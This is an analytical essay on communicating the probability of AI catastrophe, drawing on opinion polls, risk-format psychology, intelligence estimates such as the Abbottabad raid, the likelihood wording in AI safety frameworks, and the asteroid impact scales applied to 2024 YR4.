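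None of these polls repeated an extinction question from just before the episode, so they can't show how many people changed their minds because of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. That figure can't be compared with Public First's because the question and answer options were different. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had changed little since March.

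YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Hubinger's 10% wasn't high compared with the estimates ordinary people give pollsters. An earlier American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. But most people don't think of extinction by AI unprompted. When the group asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name three likely causes of human extinction, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change. So Hubinger's estimate was probably newsworthy in September more because of who gave it than because of its size.

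### How the format of a number changes its effect

Readers can't tell from a percentage alone what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, when it means that rain falls on 30% of days like tomorrow. Readers could similarly take "a 10% risk of AI catastrophe" to mean that a tenth of humanity will die. Hubinger's wording, "all humans", avoids this misreading, which the shorthand p(doom) allows.

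Forecasters can describe the chance of rain by counting similar days, but there are no similar worlds to count for AI. A writer who says "in 10 out of 100 worlds like ours, everyone dies" is inventing the group to make the number easier to picture. It may well have that effect. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when the risk of violence was given as "20%", compared with 41% when it was given as "20 out of every 100 patients", probably because the second wording made them imagine violent people.

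People also pay too much attention to the number of victims and too little to the size of the group, which psychologists call *denominator neglect*. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a disease that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100. A campaigner could exploit this by replacing "10%" with "820 million expected deaths". The arithmetic is right for a population of 8.2 billion, but in Hubinger's forecast AI either kills everyone or doesn't, so no outcome involves 820 million deaths.

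In the "1 in N" format, a larger N means a smaller risk, and many readers get this backwards. Grimes and Snively (1999), in *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks*, asked women to pick the larger of two risks. About 73% chose correctly when they saw rates per 1,000, but only 56% did when they saw the same risks as "1 in N". The public's median estimate for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million on the tournament's odds question, and some of that drop may have come from people who had little feel for how small such odds are.

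People can also pay less attention to a probability when they dread the outcome. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), people said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If readers respond to extinction in the same way, raising an estimate from 1% to 10% will hardly change how they feel, though it should matter a great deal to a government. These experiments used hypothetical shocks, diseases and patients, and nobody has shown how large the same effects are for AI.

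A comparison with a familiar risk can restore a sense of scale. A reader who knows that a commercial flight kills fewer than one passenger in ten million can see that 10% is at least a million times as high. But the flight risk is per flight and Hubinger's estimate is per decade, so a fair comparison has to state the period each figure covers. The Boeing example both describes the size of the risk and argues that nobody should accept it, so a writer making such a comparison should say which is intended.

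### "Half of AI researchers"

The aeroplane comparison was already popular in 2023, when it was used with a statistic that became less accurate as people repeated it. In a *New York Times* essay that March, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of more than 700 researchers surveyed gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. They asked whether readers would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. In a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin shortened the survey result, saying that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance of extinction from our inability to control AI.

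The figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, for which AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 researchers and received 738 replies. AI Impacts asked only some of them about losing control, and 162 answered. Their median was 10%, so "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people. Nolan notes that the typical answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general. A writer could therefore have said, with equal justification, that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

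Other details disappeared. The survey asked about extinction *or* permanent and severe disempowerment, so someone worried mainly about AI taking power could give a high answer without expecting people to die out. It also set no deadline. Nolan compares the survey's 10% with Hubinger's, but Hubinger's figure covered only extinction within ten years, which makes it a much more alarming forecast.

Dividing 81 by 4,270 to claim that only 2% of AI researchers see a serious risk would be at least as misleading, because most of the others never answered the question.

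The claim has some basis in the larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. An accurate version, though unlikely to spread widely, would be: "In a 2023 survey answered by about one in seven of the researchers contacted, 38–51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, depending on the question's wording."

### Do arguments change people's numbers?

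Two small studies asked people for a probability of AI catastrophe before and after they encountered arguments about it. The first took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes in which he raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports on the 89 whose before-and-after answers could be matched.

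The mean answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which can make the change look like 20 points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answers, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. Answers changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 of whom raised their answers and none of whom lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them.

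The split of 29 to 6 is too lopsided to be noise. But without a control group, the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of pressure to agree with a speaker the audience had just heard. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. The study also can't show whether the change lasted, or whether people who would never attend such an event would react the same way.

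The question also told people to assume that companies would continue largely unimpeded, so the audience's 70% was a conditional probability. Quoting it without the condition overstates the audience's overall estimate of the risk. Each band also had a verbal label. The lowest, "under 5%", was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", so someone who thought the risk was 4% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

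The second study, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a probability again. This study did have a control, since one of the eleven arguments was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

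People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from last at raising their probabilities, which is a problem for anyone who uses ratings of compellingness to choose a message. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise across the real arguments was about 1.3 points. If those who changed their probability had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

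The text around the argument had a larger effect. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. When it removed the counterarguments, more people raised their probability than lowered it. People also gave substantially lower initial probabilities when they chose from buttons, which included "less than 1%", than when they used a slider or a text box.

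The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, raised probabilities least. It included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". Participants' starting average was 24% and their median 11%, so a commenter suggested that they had moved towards the experts' lower number. That is plausible, and it would mean that quoting an expert probability can reassure an audience that started out more worried than the experts. But with about 45 people per argument, only about nine would have moved up and seven down in a typical group, so the ranking of the arguments could easily change if someone ran the poll again.

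### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts may give a probability of 10% without a range because they fear that a range would make them look ignorant. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts such as the British unemployment figure. People who saw a numerical range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Trust fell more among people who were told in words that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

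Later studies have mostly found the same. In *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence*, Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. British participants trusted the balanced message as much as the persuasive one on Covid vaccines, and more on nuclear power. But Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that people trusted a claim about eye protection against Covid less if they learned that the evidence for it was of low quality.

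Anyone giving an honest probability of AI catastrophe has to admit that the evidence is poor. The range may run from well under 1% to over 50%, far wider than the range around an unemployment figure. Admitting this will probably reduce trust somewhat, and that would be justified because people should rely less on a weak estimate. The findings still suggest giving the range in figures rather than vaguely mentioning uncertainty. AI companies also have little trust to lose, since 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies.

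### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Some campaigners would rather not talk about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, showing four at a time and asking which were most and least likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk ranked last of the six themes.

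In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 64% feared job losses from AI, and this was the most common fear in every state.

Still, a method that makes people choose between messages always ranks one last, even if every message works. Nobody in the test actually signed a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also report from focus groups that people rarely connect a threat to their own job with politics, and often think it is up to them to retrain. Ten months before Coxon's post, they predicted that the public would dismiss blunt messages about everyone dying, but within about 48 hours of the post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Defenders of the paper can reply that, on Lichtenberg's account, anger about data centres, a very concrete grievance, had already made people receptive.

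Campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to gain support for safety rules. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Messages citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. A campaign that relies on AI executives' beliefs may therefore widen the political gap that YouGov found.

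One reason to state the number openly is honesty. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. If they think there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, the people whose lives are at stake have a strong claim to know it. Talking about job losses instead also carries a practical risk, because public anger about jobs may lead to retraining schemes and leave the most dangerous systems alone.

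On balance, people who have an estimate of the risk of catastrophe should give it when asked. They can also campaign about harms to jobs and children, because those matter too. But using jobs as a cover for a fear of extinction would be a mistake, because voters who found out would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

### The charge of fatalism

A different objection is that p(doom) sounds like a weather forecast, so people may conclude that they can only wait for the outcome. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't said what anyone was supposed to do about the risk. Coxon did urge researchers at the labs to call for different conditions, but that doesn't help people outside the labs, such as the truck driver who said of AI in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), "I really don't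 have anything I can do to control it."

In the comments under Newport's essay, one reader was betting on extinction and advised others to prepare their personal response to it, while another felt powerless but wanted to know how people could mobilise. In Jain's poll, taken before the episode, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. They may have been fatalistic, or they may not have taken their own answer very seriously.

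The evidence for widespread fatalism is weak. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, but people who thought nothing could help would have little reason to support such a rule. At the Harvard event, participants' estimates of the risk of extinction rose, and the share who wanted that risk to be a global priority also rose slightly, from 93% to 96%.

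Readers who respond with fatalism also misread the number. A 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that it doesn't happen, and cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save about 82 million lives in expectation. Readers are more likely to see this if the forecaster gives two probabilities, such as "10% if companies carry on as they are and 4% if governments enforce safety tests". The second figure would be as much of a guess as the first, but voters would learn from it what to ask for.

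## How officials use stated likelihoods, and the wording of AI risk reports

Officials need to know how much an action would change the odds, but their advisers often leave this out. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan, writing that they would "improve effectiveness" and offered "the best prospect for success". The best available chance of success could have been 80% or 15%. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser start from this example in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). As far as they know, they were the first to test directly how security officials respond to numbers instead of words.

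### The same raid in words and in numbers

The survey participants were 407 officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 members of the public recruited online. About 62% of the officials were US officers around the rank of colonel, 13% were foreign officers, and 25% were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

In the first experiment, participants read about a possible military action, such as a raid to rescue three aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if so, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read these chances as 65% and 80%. Both groups read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more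 information.

The 199 officials at one college, Air University, read only this story.

| Average rating | Words | Numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 | −0.81 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 | +0.97 |

Each difference is nearly half a standard deviation, which is large for a change of wording.

The results were less clear for the other 208 officials, at the National War College. They read about the rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces, each with good, middling or poor odds. Stating the odds as numbers reduced their support for the rescue with middling odds by 0.92 points, much as it had at Air University. But across all the stories the drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, the average drop was 0.45 points, too large to be chance.

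The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mostly from one story. There is better evidence against the fear that numbers push officials into acting too soon, because numbers didn't consistently raise support for acting in any of the three stories. Participants who saw numbers were also slightly, though not significantly, more confident in their decisions, which makes it less likely that they held back out of confusion.

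Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers made people more cautious. Part of the reason may be that people can multiply numbers. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there, and an 80% chance of getting them out if they are, the chance of success is 52%. People can't do this calculation with "likely" and "very likely", which both sound encouraging.

The officials who saw numbers may also have thought the raid was more dangerous than those who saw words did. The risk of harming civilians was "unlikely" in one version and 35% in the other. In the experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, British readers took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average. If the officials read the word the same way, those who saw numbers were responding to a higher perceived risk, and they may have been no more careful than those who saw words.

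### When officials have to supply the number

A second experiment gave the critics more support. The War College officials and another 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven likelihood words, which the researchers converted into numbers for scoring.

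Officials who gave percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose words. Other ways of converting the words to numbers narrowed the gap to between 6% and 11%. Those giving percentages went to extremes more often, and their answers averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for those choosing words. Someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt might type 95%, but on a list of seven words the next step down from "almost certain" is "very likely", which is much lower.

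This is stronger evidence that numbers encourage overconfidence than the forecasting records of the Canadian analysts and the tournament participants, who had more practice or training. But the least accurate officials accounted for most of the gap. Excluding the bottom quarter cut it to 5%, and the more accurate half showed no significant difference.

Training also seems to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. An AI company or regulator that wants probabilities from its staff should therefore train them first. It should also be wary of very low answers, since an untrained person can be as overconfident in saying 0.1% as in saying 95%. The experiment can't show how accurate people are with very low probabilities, because its lowest word,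 "remote", covered everything up to 14%.

### The compound in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living. Intelligence officers had followed a man they suspected was bin Laden's former courier. The man had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". But the compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

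Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collect the published accounts of what Obama's advisers told him.

| Source of the estimate | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| CIA team leader on the search | 95% |
| Most of those present | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| "Red Team", told to argue against the evidence | 30% or 40% |

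Obama complained that his advisers were giving him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded the odds were about 50/50. A week after the raid he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

Obama did learn from the spread of estimates that well-informed people disagreed. Morell thought they were all looking at the same intelligence and differed because of past experience. He had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. If everyone had said bin Laden was "probably" there, Obama might not have noticed the disagreement.

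But Obama couldn't tell from the spread of estimates whose judgment to trust or whether a few more weeks of surveillance would settle the question, and advisers could have helped him with both.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that, for making a decision, a range of probabilities is always equivalent to a single probability. If one urn has 40 red marbles out of 100 and another has 80 out of 100, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of drawing red. An official who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should likewise act on 60%. If the higher estimate seems twice as believable, the official should act on (80 + 80 + 40) / 3, or about 67%.

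The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. The Red Team's job was to be sceptical, so its estimate of 40% arguably deserved less weight, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. To reach 50/50 from these figures, Obama would have had to give the Red Team about three quarters of the weight. Perhaps he found its case more convincing, but people also tend to say "fifty-fifty" when a question seems too complicated to answer.

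Obama may also have lowered the estimate out of caution. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, points out that Obama knew what had happened to Jimmy Carter, who may have lost a second term because his attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed. That was a good reason to demand better odds before ordering a raid, but it had no bearing on whether bin Laden was in the house. If officials adjust the estimate itself out of caution, they will lower it when they hope something is true and raise it when they fear it, so the same evidence can produce two different probabilities.

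The difference between 50% and 69% probably didn't matter. Obama ordered the raid believing the odds were roughly even, so he would presumably have ordered it at 69% too. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove the team leader's 95% was the best estimate, since things with a 60% chance also happen more often than not.

### When the average misleads

Averaging works for people who have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example where it fails because the evidence differs. Two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, the combined probability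 is about 84%.

A regulator who averaged five AI companies' estimates of a shared danger could likewise end up well below, or above, what the pooled evidence supports, because each company knows most about its own models and incidents. It would be better to share the evidence before collecting the estimates.

The choice of average also matters much more for rare disasters. A common alternative to the ordinary average is to convert the probabilities to odds, take their geometric mean and convert the result back to a probability. For the four Abbottabad estimates, this gives 75% instead of 69%. But if two experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the alternative is about 1%. An official given only "the average" of such estimates should ask which method was used.

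Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to give a probability and say how much it might change as new information comes in. Suppose another month of watching the compound had a 60% chance of raising the estimate that bin Laden was there from 69% to 95%, and a 40% chance of lowering it to 30%. Waiting could then prevent a pointless raid. If another month would barely change the estimate, waiting would only give bin Laden time to leave. A label such as "moderate confidence" doesn't distinguish these situations. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and officials often struggle even to define "confidence".

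It would help officials to know how much new evidence could change an estimate of AI risk, and when. A minister who is told "We put the risk at 2%, and the tests we finish in March could move that to 0.5% or 10%" has a reason to wait until March.

### A unit that kept its numbers to itself

Agencies have alternated between using and rejecting numerical probabilities. The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with them in 1976, but told its analysts in a 2015 memo that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" in its products.

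The Canadian unit whose accuracy Mandel and Barnes measured found a compromise between numbers and words. The unit, which Alan Barnes directed, covered the Middle East and Africa for the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. According to Mandel's account in Policy Options, its analysts recorded a number for each likelihood word but left the numbers out of the final reports. Within the unit, the numbers served as a reminder of what the analysts' own words meant.

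Besides fearing false precision, the analysts thought numbers were hard to work out when knowledge was incomplete (Dhami, 2018, *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, summarizing Barnes's article). They also worried that managers would use the numbers to judge their performance.

That last worry was realistic, since Barnes did score the forecasts. But the analysts did well, with 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, leaving aside a few 50/50 calls. The scores also gave managers something specific to improve. Mandel and Barnes cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 5 by moving each stated probability a step or so away from 50%.

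The unit's experience is much weaker evidence of how officials react to numbers, because its readers got only the words. They probably lost some of the analysts' accuracy as a result. Later work on the same forecasts found that accuracy drops substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the words.

About 16% of the unit's forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert. The analysts were also more underconfident about the questions that mattered most to policymakers, which Mandel attributes to pressure not to get those wrong. With this kind of caution, an analyst could report a 5% chance of a disaster whose real chance is 1%. An AI company assessing its own product has a commercial reason to understate the risk.

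### The wording in AI risk documents

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Its 2026 edition gives no probability for humans losing control of AI and describes expert opinion as divided. The first edition, in January 2025, was more specific, reporting that some experts thought loss of control within several years "implausible", some thought it "likely", and others saw a "modest-likelihood" risk. It gave no probability ranges for these terms, so a reader can't tell how far apart the experts were.

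Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of certain large-scale harms, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. The code lets them choose the format. One of its examples rates the probability as "unlikely", while another uses a percentage range. If one company rated the probability of a harm as "unlikely" and another rated the same harm at "2–5%", both would comply, but the regulator couldn't tell which company thought the risk was greater.

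The UK's National Risk Register has a much better format. Officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and place it in one of five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. These likelihoods cover two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and five years for other risks. Each of the three middle bands spans a factor of five, so the scale separates rare disasters that intelligence analysts would lump together.

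But the register doesn't use this scale for AI catastrophe. The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic (long-term) risk and gave it no likelihood, and the 2025 edition left chronic risks to a separate analysis. Officials could still place an AI catastrophe on the scale. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a decade implies a little over 5% in five years if the risk is constant, which falls in the second-highest band. The expert panel's median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow, which falls in the lowest band, and 1% if it is rapid, which is on the border between the second- and third-lowest bands. Officials would have to decide which estimate to believe, but readers would at least be able to see their decision.

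The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". A model rated "High" for biology could help people cause severe harm, but the rating doesn't mean that severe harm is probable. To release such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no probability that would count as sufficient.

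Anthropic's September 2026 system card comes closer to stating a likelihood, since "low" at least describes the risk itself.

| Document | Likelihood wording | Defined event? | Period? | Range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Experts disagree | Loosely | "Several years" in the 2025 edition | No |
| EU code of practice | Company chooses | Broad categories of harm | Not fixed | Optional |
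| UK risk register | Five numbered bands | Yes, but AI isn't scored | Two or five years | Yes |
| OpenAI framework | "Sufficiently minimize" | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic system card | "Low" | Loosely | Not in the sentence | No |

### Reasons for leaving the number out

The most defensible reason for avoiding numbers is that there is little evidence to base them on. AI companies can test whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but they have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Untrained people pushed to give a figure may also give one that is too extreme, as the second experiment by Friedman and colleagues suggests.

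When evidence is thin, a rating of "low" is just as doubtful as "about 1%". A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is small enough to accept, so it has already put some upper limit on the probability, even if nobody has written it down. If the staff think the risk could be anywhere between 0.01% and 2%, they can report that range, because readers should know how uncertain the estimate is.

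A second reason to avoid numbers is self-protection, which applies to companies as much as to intelligence analysts, since lawyers could quote a published figure in court. Individual experts have a similar incentive. At a conference session reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, said that prominent experts gain little from giving numbers: "The best they can do is tie". They already have a reputation, which a bad forecast could damage.

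This explains why companies and experts prefer words, but it gives the public no reason to accept them. The Canadian unit's example suggests that a company could publish a word and file the number behind it with a regulator, who could then compare companies and check whether "low" meant the same thing from one report to the next. The public would still see only the vague word, so this is a second-best solution, but it would be clearly better than recording no number at all.

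Of the reasons for avoiding numerical probabilities, the need for agreement among authors is the hardest to rebut. A hundred experts who can't agree on a probability may all sign a sentence that calls loss of control a serious concern. Without such sentences there might be no joint report, and governments would lose the parts the experts do agree on, such as what current models can do.

People can agree to the same sentence while meaning very different things by it, as Kent's board did in 1951. METR and Anthropic may have done the same when they agreed that certain risks were "low". If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives if "low" means 1 in 100, and 100 lives if it means 1 in 10,000. A government might well require expensive safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

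Authors can find out whether this has happened by writing down their own probabilities before they agree on the wording, as the IPCC's guidance suggests. They can publish a range if the figures are close and the spread if they aren't, but Obama's frustration shows that officials need more than a list of percentages. They also need to know which experts had seen different evidence, which had read the same evidence differently, and what new finding would bring the experts' estimates closer together.

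## Combining symbols, words and numbers: a worked AI risk statement

Astronomers warn the public about asteroids using the Torino Scale, a symbolic index calculated partly from a probability. Its levels are as easy to repeat as a reading of the Doomsday Clock, but anyone who knows an asteroid's energy and its chance of hitting Earth can work out the level, while nobody can calculate the Clock's minutes to midnight in this way.

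### Two indices with a rule behind them

Astronomers adopted the Torino scale at a conference in Turin in 1999. It has levels from 0 (effectively no danger) to 10 (a certain collision that could end civilization). The level depends on the probability of an impact and its energy in megatons of TNT. For example, an asteroid that would release between 1 and 100 megatons is at level 3 if its chance of hitting Earth is at least 1% but below 99%. The level does not depend on how soon the impact would come, so the scale's creator, Richard Binzel, recommended in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) that astronomers always report the date along with the level.

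The scale still needed good wording. Level 1 originally meant "events meriting careful monitoring", and newspapers made too much of asteroids that reached it. In 2005 astronomers renamed the level "normal". Binzel said the new version was meant partly to "assuage concerns about doomsday collisions", as Rayl (2005) reported for The Planetary Society.

Whole-number levels also hide large differences and exaggerate small ones. Level 3 covers both a 3% chance and a 90% chance. When three monitoring centres first assessed the asteroid 2024 YR4, their probabilities differed by less than 20%, but two centres put it at level 1 and the third at level 0 (Borzych 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA).

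Specialists wanted something finer. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the *background* risk, meaning the chance that any asteroid with at least the same energy hits Earth before the date in question. The formula is

P = log₁₀ [ *p* / (*f* × *T*) ],

where *p* is the probability of the impact, *T* is the number of years until it would happen, and *f* is the yearly frequency of impacts with at least that energy. For an energy of *E* megatons, *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−4/5). A value of 0 means the asteroid is exactly as threatening as the background. Each step of 1 up or down means ten times more or ten times less.

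On 18 February 2025, NASA gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.07% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, 7.84 years later. At the size NASA assumed, the impact would have released energy equivalent to about 7.7 megatons of TNT.

- The yearly frequency is 0.03 × 7.7^(−4/5) = 0.0059, or one such impact about every 170 years.
- Over 7.84 years, the background risk is 0.0059 × 7.84 = 0.046, or 4.6%.
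- The ratio is 0.0307 / 0.046 = 0.67, and its logarithm is −0.18.

So even at its most alarming, this asteroid was about two thirds as threatening as all the others of its size or larger put together. People still had reason to pay attention to it. Governments can prepare for an impact with a known date and rough path, for example by trying to deflect the asteroid or evacuating a region, but they can't do that for an asteroid nobody has found.

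Chesley and colleagues said they didn't intend the Palermo scale for the public. Few people would know how to interpret −0.18, and some might think a negative number means the danger is less than zero.

### The asteroid that reached level 3

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 km away. The table gives NASA's probabilities of an impact in 2032 and what space agencies told the public.

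| Date | Probability | Torino level | What the agencies said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 0.1% | 1 | Listed on NASA's risk page |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | 3 | Almost a 99% chance of a safe pass; the figure could reach "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1% |
| Early February | 2.3% | 3 | Still "an extremely low possibility"; it might keep rising, or new data might rule out an impact |
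| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | The highest NASA had recorded for an object this size or larger |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 | One night of new observations had halved it |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 | Monitoring would continue |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | No significant chance of an impact for a century |

The January text comes from the first real warning by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) has a short table giving the probability, the date, the places at risk, the likely damage, the source of the figures and the timing of the next update. It also calls an impact "unlikely", a word that American intelligence analysts reserve for 20–45%. That did little harm, because readers could see the 1.3% figure a few lines above. Most of the later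 wording comes from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

On the day of the peak, when its own estimate was 2.8%, the European Space Agency said the rise was expected (ESA, 2025). Astronomers can't know exactly where an asteroid will be in eight years, so they calculate a region of possible positions, which shrinks as they make more observations. The probability of impact rises while Earth is still inside the region, because Earth takes up a growing share of it, and drops sharply once Earth falls outside.

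In a simplified version, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line 2 million km long that crosses Earth. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of a hit is about 0.6%. If new data shorten the line to 400,000 km and it still crosses Earth, the chance rises to 3.2%. If more data shorten it to 200,000 km and it no longer crosses Earth, the chance falls to zero. The real figures followed this pattern. The uncertainty in the asteroid's closest approach shrank from about 1.6 million km either way in late January to 207,000 km on 23 February, when the best estimate was a miss by 268,000 km.

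A good probability estimate can be likely to rise, as long as it isn't expected to rise *on average*. Suppose the probability is 2%, and tomorrow's observations have an 80% chance of raising it to 2.5% and a 20% chance of cutting it to zero. The average of the possible results is still 2%. By the same reasoning, when the estimate was 1.3% in January, the chance of it ever reaching 10% was at most 13%. Borzych notes that further observations soon lower the probability for most newly discovered asteroids.

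NASA's estimate of the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon followed the same pattern. It rose from 0.8% to 1.7% during February 2025 and later to about 4%. A year later the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) puts the asteroid's closest approach to the Moon at about 22,900 km and excludes any impact on Earth for the next 100 years.

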